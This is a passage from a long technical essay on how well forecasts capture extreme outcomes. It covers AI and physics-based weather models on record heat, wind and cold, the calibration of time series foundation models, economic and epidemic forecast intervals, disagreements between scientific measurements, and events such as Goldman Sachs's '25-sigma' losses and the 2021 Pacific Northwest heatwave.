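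Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if their forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme value in the training data, whereas physical equations have no such limit. The same pattern appeared in the 2018 data. To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, they also compared HRES with GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. They expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble because they learn from the same historical data.

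*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), both from October 2026, dispute that conclusion. Both point out that a model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Such a forecast must fall short, on average, when the outcome is extreme.

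Suppose the record high is 39°C and, given everything a forecaster can know two days ahead, a day's high follows a Gaussian with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. A perfect forecast of the average is 38°C, so it never predicts a record on such days, although 16% of them break one. Highs above 39°C average 39.5°C, so the forecast is 1.5°C too low on average on those days. It is 2.4°C too low on average when the high passes 40°C, and 3.3°C too low when it passes 41°C. The shortfall grows almost linearly, as Zhang and colleagues observed, even though nothing in this example caps what the model can forecast.

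This explains the missing records better than it explains the smaller errors of HRES. If HRES were a random draw from the correct distribution, it would predict records as often as they occur. But its forecasts for record-breaking days would still average 38°C, and their random scatter would make the typical error larger than that of the average forecast. The heat study reports that HRES was above the ensemble mean in more than 80% of record cases in 2022, and attributes this to a single run not being pulled towards the average. But a run drawn at random from the ensemble would be above the mean only about half the time. So HRES must either contain information that the ensemble mean lacks, perhaps because of its finer resolution, or share a bias with the data used to check it.

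Van Velthoven and colleagues found evidence of the second effect. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues had followed common practice and checked each system against its own reference. They used ERA5 for the AI models and the HRES analysis, which is the starting state of later HRES forecasts, for HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. They kept the set of records found in ERA5 and changed only the data they used to measure the errors. The table gives root-mean-square errors for forecasts two days ahead.

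| Records and error reference | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, ERA5 (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat, HRES analysis (°C) | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Wind, ERA5 (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind, HRES analysis (m/s) | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For heat, the ranking reverses when the reference changes, so these errors do not show which system forecast records better. For wind, HRES did better against both references, so Zhang and colleagues' claim is better supported, although the selection effect applies there too.

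### Record heat in 2022

A fairer test is whether a forecast gives records the right probability. The heat study applied this test to two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), and to the European ensemble. All the forecasts started from ECMWF's operational estimates of the atmosphere, and the study checked them against the HRES analysis over land in 2022. It also tested a statistically corrected version of the European ensemble that used a Gaussian distribution.

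The occurrence ratios (observed records divided by forecast records) and Brier scores in the table are for forecasts three days ahead, while the shares of missed records cover lead times from 12 hours to five days.

| Forecast | Occurrence ratio for records | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records |
|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble, raw | 1.48 | 39–45% | – |
| European ensemble, Gaussian correction | 0.72 | 9–16% | 14% |
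| WeatherGen | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 9–17% | 24% |

Records were 48% more common than the raw European ensemble implied, while WeatherNext 2 predicted almost the right number. Both AI ensembles also predicted close to the right distribution of temperatures above the records. This is strong evidence that AI models can give enough probability to local records.

The shares of records that exceed every ensemble member are harder to interpret. Even with a calibrated ensemble, more than the usual 2% of records should exceed the highest member, because records are by definition unusually high outcomes. A forecaster can also lower this share by making the ensemble too wide.

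The raw ensemble was too narrow. At short lead times, its spread was 65% to 70% of its typical error. If the errors were Gaussian, a spread equal to 70% of the typical error would make a 95% interval miss 17% of outcomes. Observations also fell above the whole ensemble much more often than below it. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every member of the European forecasts issued 36 and 12 hours earlier, whereas the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

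The AI ensembles also improved the Brier score for records by 7% to 19% when compared with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. Yet 50% to 52% of station records were above every AI member, compared with 62% to 63% for the raw European ensemble. A forecast for a grid cell about 25 km across probably smooths out many local peaks, so the good calibration on the grid may not apply at a single site.

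### A Gaussian tail that was too heavy

Weather services routinely correct their ensembles with statistics. The heat study used a common method called ensemble model output statistics, which replaces the 50 members with a Gaussian:

mean = a + b × ensemble mean + seasonal terms,

variance = γ + δ × ensemble variance.

The study estimated the coefficients separately for each grid cell and lead time, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. If γ is 0.5 and δ is 1.5, for example, an ensemble variance of 1 becomes a forecast variance of 2, which widens every interval by 41%.

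After the correction, the forecasts overpredicted heat records, which they had previously underpredicted. An occurrence ratio of 0.72 means that the Gaussian forecasts implied 39% more heat records than occurred. A Gaussian would imply too few records if the true errors followed a Student-t distribution, but the study suggests that its tail was too heavy for record temperatures.

A bounded upper tail would have this effect. For example, forecast errors could match a Gaussian up to its 95% quantile, 1.64σ, but above that follow a Pareto tail with shape parameter ξ = −0.3 and the same average excess. About 1% of errors would still exceed 2.33σ under both distributions. With the bounded tail, however, only 0.05% would exceed 3σ, compared with 0.135% for the Gaussian, an occurrence ratio of 0.37, and none could exceed 3.5σ. The extreme value models discussed earlier describe temperatures over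 many years, while this tail describes the outcomes around one forecast. A ceiling on temperature would limit both if the forecast were close to it.

The shape of the distribution may not be the whole explanation. The ratio was already 0.89 for temperatures above the 90% quantile, so the forecasts also gave too much probability to fairly ordinary heat. A general error in spread is an unlikely cause, because the corrected forecasts had about the right spread on average, but a σ that was too large only on hot days could produce the same pattern.

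The Gaussian forecast's Brier score for records was 14% better than the raw ensemble's, because correcting the width and bias helped more than the wrong tail shape hurt. As with the banks, much of the failure at these levels came from forecasts that were too narrow. A heavier tail will not always correct the remaining error, and record heat may need a lighter one. But a firm upper bound on temperature would be risky, as the 2021 heatwave in western North America showed.

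### Heat, cold and wind beyond the old record

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a reduced version of GenCast) with the European ensemble. Their test year was also 2022, but they used a coarser grid, ERA5 as the main reference and lead times of two to ten days. To see how the systems did beyond the old records, they raised the threshold in steps. The depth of each step is the number of standard deviations above the record, based on how much the month's most extreme value varies locally from year to year. If July's hottest temperature has a standard deviation of 1.5°C, a depth of 2 means 3°C above the July record.

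They compared the systems with the threshold-weighted CRPS, which also penalises false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the European ensemble for heat records and 34–41% better for cold records. Ten days ahead, these advantages shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. The AI ensembles also scored better for records broken by larger margins, except that U-Cast scored 4% worse ten days ahead for cold records broken by the largest margin.

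The AI ensembles compared less favourably on wind. Two days ahead, three of them scored 16% to 19% better than the European ensemble at the record level, but GenCast-mini scored 29% worse. ArchesWeatherGen kept an advantage at all depths and lead times. U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 lost theirs for deeper records at longer lead times, and ten days ahead both scored about 5% worse at a depth of 2.

The AI ensembles had their largest advantage for heat at a depth of 2, where they scored 55% to 62% better than the European ensemble two days ahead. This result is also the least informative, because only 28 cases passed that threshold and many of them may have belonged to the same few heatwaves. The European ensemble implied about eight times as many such cases as occurred, an occurrence ratio of 0.12. The AI ensembles' ratios ranged from 0.40 to 1.56, so they were not well calibrated either, but they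 gave far fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the European ensemble's.

Forecasting rare events involves both avoiding false alarms and anticipating the events that happen. The cold results are better evidence of the second skill. On the 203 cases of record cold at a depth of 2, WeatherNext 2's weighted penalty was about half the European ensemble's for forecasts made two days ahead.

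### Reference data and the size of the sample

The heat study found that records in the HRES analysis were more common than the European ensemble implied. Van Velthoven and colleagues, using ERA5, found that the deepest records were much rarer than the ensemble implied. The two studies differ in the depth of the records they describe, and a record in one reference dataset is often not a record in the other. On the heat study's grid, the HRES analysis contained 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 cases were in both. The HRES analysis has much finer resolution, and its temperatures differ most from those of ERA5 over mountains.

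AI models tend to score best against the data they were trained on. When the heat study switched to ERA5 for verification, the operational AI ensembles, which their developers had adjusted to the HRES analysis, lost most of their advantage. For records at midnight UTC three days ahead, they had worse Brier scores than the European ensemble. Conversely, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the European ensemble in 2020 against ERA5 but not against the HRES analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues similarly found that, against the HRES analysis, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally scored worse than the European one at the old heat record, although most regained an advantage at thresholds further above it.

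The station readings are therefore the best evidence that the AI advantage for heat is real, because no developer trained these models directly on them. But both ensemble studies take their main results from a single year and cover only temperature and wind. The heat study's uncertainty estimates come from resampling the year's 73 five-day blocks, which accounts for weather that lasts several days but not for how results would change in a year with different heatwaves.

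*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 peer-reviewed papers, still favours physics-based models for records. However, only a handful of the papers explicitly covered records, and nearly all of those tested models that forecast an average. The review left out preprints, such as the two October studies, but acknowledges that unpublished results conflict. For heat, the ensemble studies are more relevant to tail coverage because they test probabilities. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now doing its own evaluation of AI ensembles.

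### Learning extremes from other regions

When weather breaks a local record, a global model may still have been trained on similar weather from elsewhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, examined the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. An average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over an area 100 km across, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm. FuXi predicted the timing of the storm but forecast a peak below 33 mm.

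GraphCast could have reached that value by extrapolating from weaker storms around Dubai, or by applying what it had learned from equally strong storms of the same type in other regions. Sun and colleagues call the second explanation translocation. The training data contained many such storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers found no evidence of extrapolation. They also found that inputs from locations around the world had some influence on GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai. This shows that GraphCast could use distant information, but not that it learned to forecast the storm from similar ones elsewhere. A direct test would require retraining it without the similar storms, which was too expensive.

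The team had done such a test on tropical cyclones with a smaller model, FourCastNet. When they removed all category 3 to 5 cyclones from the training data, the model could not forecast category 5 storms. When they removed those cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model still had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in that basin.

Newer work supports the same explanation. Messori and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which ECMWF's AI model forecast the Dubai rain up to eight days ahead, as GraphCast did. *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, also attributes this ability to learning from other regions.

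An event that is unprecedented in one region may not be unprecedented for a model trained on global data. A Pareto tail fitted only to Dubai's rainfall would have to extrapolate to twice the largest value in its data, while a global model can learn from storms of that size elsewhere. This helps less when few places have had a comparable event. Sun and colleagues found that GraphCast gave poor five-day forecasts for five of the heaviest storms of the same type in the Northern Hemisphere between 2020 and 2023, each with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours.

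## Published intervals compared with outcomes in economics, epidemics and science

Economists have far fewer outcomes to check than weather forecasters do, because annual growth provides only one outcome per country per year. Audits of economic forecasts, and of many others, therefore mostly test 80% or 95% intervals. These tests can show that an interval is too wide or too narrow, but they reveal little about the shape of the tail. The main exception is a comparison of 41,000 scientific measurements.

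### Time series and pretrained models

The 71% to 87% coverage of nominal 95% intervals mentioned earlier comes from Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2002) in *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods*. According to R-bloggers, they measured it on data not used to fit the models.

Many forecasters now use time series foundation models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of series that can forecast a new series without further training. Most output a set of quantiles, so they don't have to assume a Gaussian distribution. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five of these models on six datasets, at quantiles from 10% to 90%. On five datasets, the share of outcomes below a quantile differed from the stated share by 1 to 8 percentage points on average. On the sixth, US patent filings, it differed by 15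 to 26 points.

Adler and colleagues conclude that these models are better calibrated than older methods, but their version of ARIMA, a standard statistical model, seems to have been faulty. ARIMA's intervals for pure Gaussian noise should be almost exactly right, but they were twice as wide as they should have been. Averaged over four coverage levels, they contained 24 percentage points more outcomes than stated, which is almost exactly the excess that doubling a correct σ would produce.

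They also retrained the output stage of each model to produce a Gaussian, a Student-t distribution or a mixture. The Gaussian versions gave intervals that were consistently too wide at levels from 20% to 80%. The wrong shape could explain this, since a Gaussian 50% interval contains 67% of outcomes in the earlier example of Student-t errors. A σ that is too large could also explain it.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) audited 14 models on 55 dataset configurations and checked four of the models at more extreme quantiles. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated and actual share of outcomes below each quantile.

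| Quantile | Moirai-Base | Chronos-2 | Chronos-T5-Small | Sundial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 20.2 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 10.2 | 11.0 | 11.8 |

The audit's conclusion that the errors of the two better models shrink towards the tails is true in percentage points, but an error of 1 point at the 1% quantile is as large as the stated probability. Some of that error may be noise, because the check included datasets with as few as 50 forecast windows. With 50 independent outcomes, even a perfect 1% quantile would show an average error of 1.2 points.

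Sundial's main problem is that its intervals are too narrow. Its 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. If its errors were Gaussian, this would mean that its σ was too small by a factor of 2.4 and that its 98% intervals would miss 34% of outcomes. Its errors at the 1% and 99% quantiles imply that it missed about 30%, so its tails were no worse than a σ that small would explain.

Good overall coverage can hide errors that cancel. *t₀* (2026), which presents another pretrained model, reports that coverage pooled over 97 tasks was within 1.4 percentage points of nominal at all eleven levels tested. In the audit of 14 models, calibration errors were 40% larger on average when the researchers measured them separately for each forecast horizon. Errors also cancelled between high and low forecasts. When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile, although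 its overall calibration looked good.

A forecaster can use past outcomes to correct a model's stated probability levels. On a Seattle traffic series, this raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. But a correction learned from the middle of the distribution may not carry over to the tail. Isotonic recalibration, a common method, treated the 1% quantile like the 10% quantile when it was fitted only to the quantiles from 10% to 90%. Across four models, this raised the average error at the 1% quantile from 7.7 to 10.3 points. A method that extrapolated along a smooth curve reduced the error to 3.9 points.

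Intervals can also become much too narrow at long horizons when a model forecasts a block of steps, adds its central forecast to the data as if it had happened, and continues from there. This discards the uncertainty in the first block. Continuing from many randomly sampled paths preserves more of that uncertainty, and Adler and colleagues found that it gave better calibration than continuing from a few fixed quantiles.

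Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, tested 80% intervals for the number of vehicles at a Romanian junction. Over a 30-minute horizon, TimesFM's intervals contained 7% of outcomes and Moirai 2.0's contained 24%. Toto's coverage stayed within 7 percentage points of 80%, which Michael et al. attribute to its Student-t output. That explanation is doubtful, because Chronos-2 and TiRex output quantiles and did at least as well, and an 80% interval depends little on the tail. The series also lasts about two hours, long enough for only two separate tests at that horizon.

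None of these results concerns a 99.9% interval. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) include the model's outermost quantiles, 1% and 99%, to improve its coverage of rare events.

### Economic forecasts and the pandemic

Most official economic forecasts are published without intervals that can be compared with outcomes. In *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2024) found that only two G7 central banks, the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve, clearly quantified uncertainty in their main forecast reports. The Federal Reserve's ranges extend above and below the forecast by the root-mean-square error of past forecasts, so they would cover roughly 70% of outcomes if errors were Gaussian. The Bank of England's fan charts show a skewed distribution that reflects the Bank's judgement.

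One extreme year can distort a forecast interval calculated from past squared errors. Suppose ten of the last eleven annual growth forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 1 percentage point, and the forecast for 2020 missed by 8. The root-mean-square error over all eleven is 2.6, so a Gaussian 80% interval widens from ±1.3 to ±3.3. If later errors return to their old size and are Gaussian, the wider interval will contain 99.9% of them.

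Becker and colleagues use quantiles of past errors, ranking the International Monetary Fund's last eleven absolute forecast errors and taking the ninth smallest as the half-width of the 80% interval. If a pandemic-sized error replaces an ordinary one, the half-width rises at most to the original tenth-smallest error, whether the new error is 8 points or 80. Because the method ignores the size of the largest errors, it is useless for the tail, and eleven past errors are too few to support even a 95% interval.

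In a test on forecasts for 2013 to 2023, both the 50% and 80% intervals had close to nominal coverage. So did the intervals from three statistical models, one of which took its intervals directly from its assumed distribution. The pandemic had little visible effect on coverage because an 80% interval should miss in about two of eleven years, and 2020 could be one of those two, however large the error.

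In *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, Krüger and Plett (2024) compared a Gaussian method with more flexible ones. For each method, the intervals were wider when more time remained until the end of the target year. The table shows how often outcomes fell within the 80% intervals.

| Forecast | Gaussian | Quantiles, assuming symmetry | Flexible quantiles | Economists' average distribution |
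|---|---|---|---|---|
| German growth, 1991–2022 | 79% | 79% | 78% | – |
| US growth, 1981–2022 | 77% | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| US inflation, 1981–2022 | 78% | 79% | 72% | 86% |

The Gaussian did slightly better than the most flexible method in every row, probably because, with few independent years of data, the extra flexibility added more noise than realism. Quantiles are less sensitive to one extreme year, but these records do not show that they give better 80% coverage than a Gaussian. The records also do not show that a Gaussian is reliable farther into the tails. Forecasts of German and US growth made before mid-March 2020 had errors that were very large relative to the rest of the data and fell far outside the Gaussian 80% limits.

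### Censored forecasts and weighted scenarios

Forecasters can leave the size of extreme errors unspecified if past errors cannot establish it. Mitchell and Weale (2023), in *Censored density forecasts*, propose giving a full distribution for the central region and only a total probability for outcomes outside it. For example, a forecast might describe growth between −1% and 4% in detail and give a 10% chance of growth outside that range. They fitted such distributions to past errors from the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England and got much more stable estimates than with ordinary distributions.

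A censored forecast can still be wrong about how often extremes occur, which users can check by counting them. It avoids the false precision of a Gaussian tail, but it is little help to someone who has to prepare for a fall of 10% rather than 2%.

Central banks often describe such cases with scenarios, for example a recession that starts in the financial system, but usually give them no probabilities. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, propose a way to add them. The paper is a Federal Reserve staff working paper, and the Federal Reserve's Board has not endorsed it. The method treats the baseline forecast and each scenario as a predictive distribution and mixes them:

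combined forecast = w₀ × baseline + w₁ × scenario 1 + w₂ × scenario 2 + …

The weights add up to 1, and the method chooses them so that the mixture matches a separate reference distribution as closely as possible.

For example, suppose the baseline forecast for growth is a Gaussian with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 point, and a recession scenario has a mean of −2% and the same standard deviation. If the baseline has a weight of 90% and the recession 10%, the chance of growth below −2% is 5%. A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the mixture gives 1.1%. Adding scenarios can therefore change the shape of a forecast distribution's tail as well as the distribution's width.

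The quality of the weights depends on the reference distribution. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* tried two for December 2018. With the fatter-tailed one, the method spread its weight over several scenarios and implied modest downside risk. With the other, which was close to the baseline, most of the weight went to the baseline. The method also needs well-chosen scenarios. An earlier version, in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025), produced too light a tail for 2008 because no scenario gave enough probability to a severe fall in output. Staff can use such a mismatch to detect a missing scenario, but only if the reference distribution already includes the danger.

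The Banque de France (2026) has adapted the approach to judge how plausible its own scenarios are. These applications show how to assign weights, but not whether events given a 5% weight happen 5% of the time.

### Experts' own ranges

The last column of the table of 80% intervals comes from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists assign probabilities to ranges of growth and inflation. Their average distribution was too wide. For inflation, its 80% intervals were about 75% wider than those Krüger and Plett calculated from past errors. The excess was greatest at short horizons, when much of the year's data was already available.

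Averaging explains part of this. If two economists issue Gaussian forecasts with a standard deviation of 1 point, one centred on 1% and the other on 3%, the average of their distributions has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, because it includes their disagreement as well as the uncertainty each stated. When Krüger and Plett averaged the economists' quantiles instead, the intervals became shorter and their coverage fell.

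Individuals, by contrast, often give intervals that are too narrow. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, examined more than 13,300 forecasts of US stock market returns by senior finance executives. The executives' 80% intervals contained the outcome only 36% of the time. If the errors were Gaussian and the intervals well centred, σ would be too small by a factor of 2.7. Because the executives were forecasting the same market, there were far fewer than 13,300 independent outcomes.

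Laboratory studies avoid that problem by asking many unrelated questions with known answers. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people's intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as needed. Part of the overconfidence came from inconsistency, because people made some intervals too wide and others too narrow. Making every interval 2.5 times as wide would correct the average width but not the inconsistency. That inconsistency gives the pooled errors a heavier tail, as changing variance does. The participants were mostly not experts in the subjects, so the exact figures may not apply to specialists.

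### COVID-19 and influenza forecasts

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many research teams in a common format. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of reported cases from 24 teams, one to four weeks ahead. While cases were rising in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the 95% intervals contained the reported number.

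Either intervals that are too narrow or forecasts with the wrong centre could cause such a failure. With Gaussian errors, coverage of a 95% interval falls to 50% if σ is too small by a factor of 2.9, or if σ is correct but the forecast is about two standard deviations too low. Forecasts are likely to be too low when a wave begins, because a model that continues the recent trend will underestimate in many places at once. If that is the cause, widening every interval would make forecasts needlessly vague in stable weeks.

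The millions of forecasts also covered only a few waves, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. Teams submitted case forecasts as seven quantiles, the lowest at 2.5% and the highest at 97.5%, so these forecasts can't be used to check a 99% interval.

Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* that the coverage of 95% prediction intervals worsened at longer horizons, and that even combined forecasts performed poorly when hospital admissions changed quickly.

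### Disagreements between scientific measurements

A scientific measurement comes with a stated uncertainty, much like a forecast, but the true value is usually unknown. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, therefore compared measurements of the same quantity with each other. The study covered 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For two measurements x₁ and x₂ with standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂, the size of the disagreement is

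z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²).

The first row of the table below shows what to expect if the errors are independent and Gaussian and the uncertainties are right. In the interlaboratory studies, different laboratories measure the same thing without knowing the expected answer.

| Field | z above 2 | z above 5 | z above 10 | Value that 95% of pairs stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian expectation | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically 0 | 1.96 |
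| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 4.0 |
| Interlaboratory studies | 35% | 12% | 4.2% | 9.0 |

Disagreements beyond 5σ between pairs of measurements were about 35,000 times as common as Gaussian errors would predict in medicine and 210,000 times as common in the interlaboratory studies. Because these ratios count pairs, they overstate the number of bad measurements. If one of ten measurements is badly wrong and the rest agree, 9 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 20%. But Bailey also estimated the distribution of individual measurements, and its tails were slightly heavier than those of the pairwise differences.

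The study covers enough of the tail to distinguish errors in the assumed width of the distribution from errors in its assumed shape. In medicine, multiplying all the stated uncertainties by 1.8 would correct the 95% intervals. A Gaussian with that width would put 0.5% of disagreements beyond 5 of the original standard uncertainties, but the actual share was 2%, four times as high. It would put 2 in 100 million beyond 10, but the actual share was 0.3%, more than 100,000 times as high.

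Student-t distributions with 1.6 to 3.3 degrees of freedom fitted the data from the four fields best. In nuclear physics, the fitted width of the central part was 0.9 times the stated uncertainty, so the scientists had slightly overestimated their typical errors, but they still had far too many extreme disagreements. In the interlaboratory studies, the fitted width was 1.6 times the stated uncertainty, so the laboratories had underestimated their typical errors and also had too many extreme disagreements.

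Bailey attributes the tails mainly to mistakes and unknown systematic effects. Scientists can estimate random scatter by repeating a measurement, but repetition does not reveal an error that affects every repeat. At CERN, physicists measuring the mass of the Z boson eventually traced unexplained variations to electric currents from nearby railway lines, an effect no one had included in the uncertainty. In a more obvious error, from a comparison of radioactivity in water, a laboratory reported about 139,352 units, give or take 0.82, when the true value was about 31.

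Medical trials can disagree without any measurement error because they study different populations. The largest inconsistency in the medical data concerned fever after two types of whooping cough vaccine, and those trials defined and reported minor side effects differently.

Bailey (2018), in *Why outliers are good for science*, reports that 17% of the differences among measurements of Newton's gravitational constant exceeded 5σ, and one reached 65σ. The 65σ difference involved a 1996 result from Germany's national metrology institute. It took eight years to find the probable cause, overlooked variations in the electrical properties of a new component.

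Better instruments do not necessarily make the tails lighter, because errors once too small to matter become important as precision improves. Some well-established measurements are closer to Gaussian. For physical standards such as mass and length, results from six leading national laboratories had about ten degrees of freedom. The same laboratories' chemical analyses had only about two, so skill and care alone do not explain the difference.

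Measurements can also agree closely because they share an error. Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge in 1913, and for more than a decade further measurements by him and his former students agreed with that result. In the 1930s, results from a new X-ray method disagreed, and physicists found that the earlier work had used a slightly wrong value for the viscosity of air.

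## What a single event judged nearly impossible can show

A Gaussian error model gives large deviations so little probability that a single one can discredit it. But one event rarely shows which assumption failed, and people usually choose to examine such events because they are surprising.

### Goldman Sachs in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many hedge funds that picked shares with statistical models had record losses. By then, Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund had lost 27% since the start of the year. According to Euromoney's *Monday August 13*, Goldman and outside investors put $3 billion into the $3.6 billion fund. Goldman's finance chief, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

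Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* how rare extreme trading losses would be if daily results were Gaussian. With 250 trading days a year, a loss of 5σ or more should occur about once in 14,000 years. A loss of 25σ or more should occur once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, whereas press reports had suggested once in 100,000 years.

In a footnote, Dowd and colleagues dismiss the objection that real losses have fatter tails, arguing that the probability would remain negligible even if it were 10¹⁰⁰ times higher. This is wrong for a tail as heavy as that of the earlier Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, under which a 25σ loss occurs about once in 300 years. Among several hundred independent funds, at least one would have such a loss in most years. But the heavy tail does not explain the run of losses, because two in a row would occur only about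 once in 22 million years if days were independent.

An estimate of σ that was far too small would explain the run better. If the true σ had risen to eight times Goldman's estimate, a 25σ loss would have been a 3.1σ loss. An error that large was possible, since the standard deviation of daily results at four large US banks rose by a factor of 3 to 16 in the same crisis. The financial journalist Felix Salmon doubted at the time that markets had been volatile enough to justify Viniar's figure (*One Question for David Viniar*).

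The funds' losses also seem to have had a common cause. Khandani and Lo report losses of 5% to 30% for the month to date at some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds. In later work, they note that the losses seemed concentrated in funds with similar strategies. Their "unwind hypothesis" is that one or more funds sold their holdings quickly, which moved prices against the others and forced further sales. A σ estimated from calmer months would not include that risk.

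Business Standard's *Fat-tailed statements* reports that in January 2015, Viniar's successor called a jump in the Swiss franc "something like a 20-plus standard deviation move". Switzerland's central bank had been holding the franc down against the euro and had just stopped. As with the Korean won before 1997, earlier price changes gave little information about what would follow.

### Updating on one 5σ error

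Under Bayes' rule, a surprising event multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the event's probabilities under the two. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* applies this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 after what its partners called a 10σ event. A 10σ loss is about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as probable under the Student-t as under a Gaussian. If these are the only two explanations, someone who initially gave the Student-t a one-in-a-billion chance should be almost certain of it after such a loss.

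Even a 5σ error can change the conclusion. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 1% chance that errors follow the Student-t and a 99% chance that they are Gaussian, then learns that at least one of the last 1,000 daily errors exceeded 5σ. This has a probability of 96% under the Student-t and 0.057% under the Gaussian, a ratio of about 1,700. The odds for the Student-t therefore rise from 1:99 to about 17:1, a probability of 94%. If the forecaster instead learns that there was exactly one such error, the probability is only 69%, because about three would be expected under the Student-t.

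The answer changes again if the stated σ may be wrong. The table adds a 10% chance that errors are Gaussian but their true σ is 1.5 times the stated value, in which case a "5σ" error is only a 3.3σ error.

| Explanation | Initial probability | After at least one 5σ error | After exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, stated σ correct | 89% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Gaussian, true σ 1.5 times as large | 10% | 85% | 95% |
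| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1% | 14% | 3% |

The original model is almost certainly wrong either way, but a wrong σ is now the most likely explanation. The Student-t still matters for forecasts of larger errors. Weighted by its 14% probability, it contributes a chance of about 1 in 17,000 that the next day's error will exceed 10 times the stated σ. The two Gaussian explanations add practically nothing.

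These calculations ignore the sizes of the other errors, which would distinguish between the explanations much more reliably. Out of 1,000 errors, about 383 should fall within half the stated σ if the original Gaussian is right, 261 if σ is too small, and 550 under the Student-t. If the actual number is close to 383, neither alternative fits well, and a Gaussian with occasional shocks might be a better explanation. Updating on the event alone makes sense mainly when outsiders have no other data, as with Viniar's remark.

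### The Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the northwestern United States and western Canada broke records by several degrees and caused hundreds of deaths, possibly more than a thousand. The village of Lytton reached 49.6°C, a Canadian record. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) attributes the heatwave to a very strong ridge of high pressure, extra heat from a storm over the Pacific, sinking air and intense midsummer sun. Earlier heatwaves had similar causes, but several of those causes were stronger in 2021 than in any comparable event on record.

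In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heatwave on the Pacific Coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues averaged temperatures over a region that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. The hottest day of 2021 averaged 39.7°C, compared with a previous record of 34.0°C. They fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to each year's hottest day from 1950 to 2020, allowing its location parameter to rise with global temperature. The fitted distribution had an upper limit of 35.5°C, give or take 1.3°C.

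With location m, scale b and a negative shape parameter ξ, this limit is

m + b/|ξ|.

If b is 1.7°C, the limit is 4.3°C above m when ξ = −0.4, roughly the fitted value, and 8.5°C above m when ξ = −0.2. When ξ = 0, there is no limit. Seventy-one yearly values are too few to distinguish these cases reliably. Even after Philip and colleagues added 2021 to the data, the 95% confidence interval for ξ ran from −0.5 to 0.

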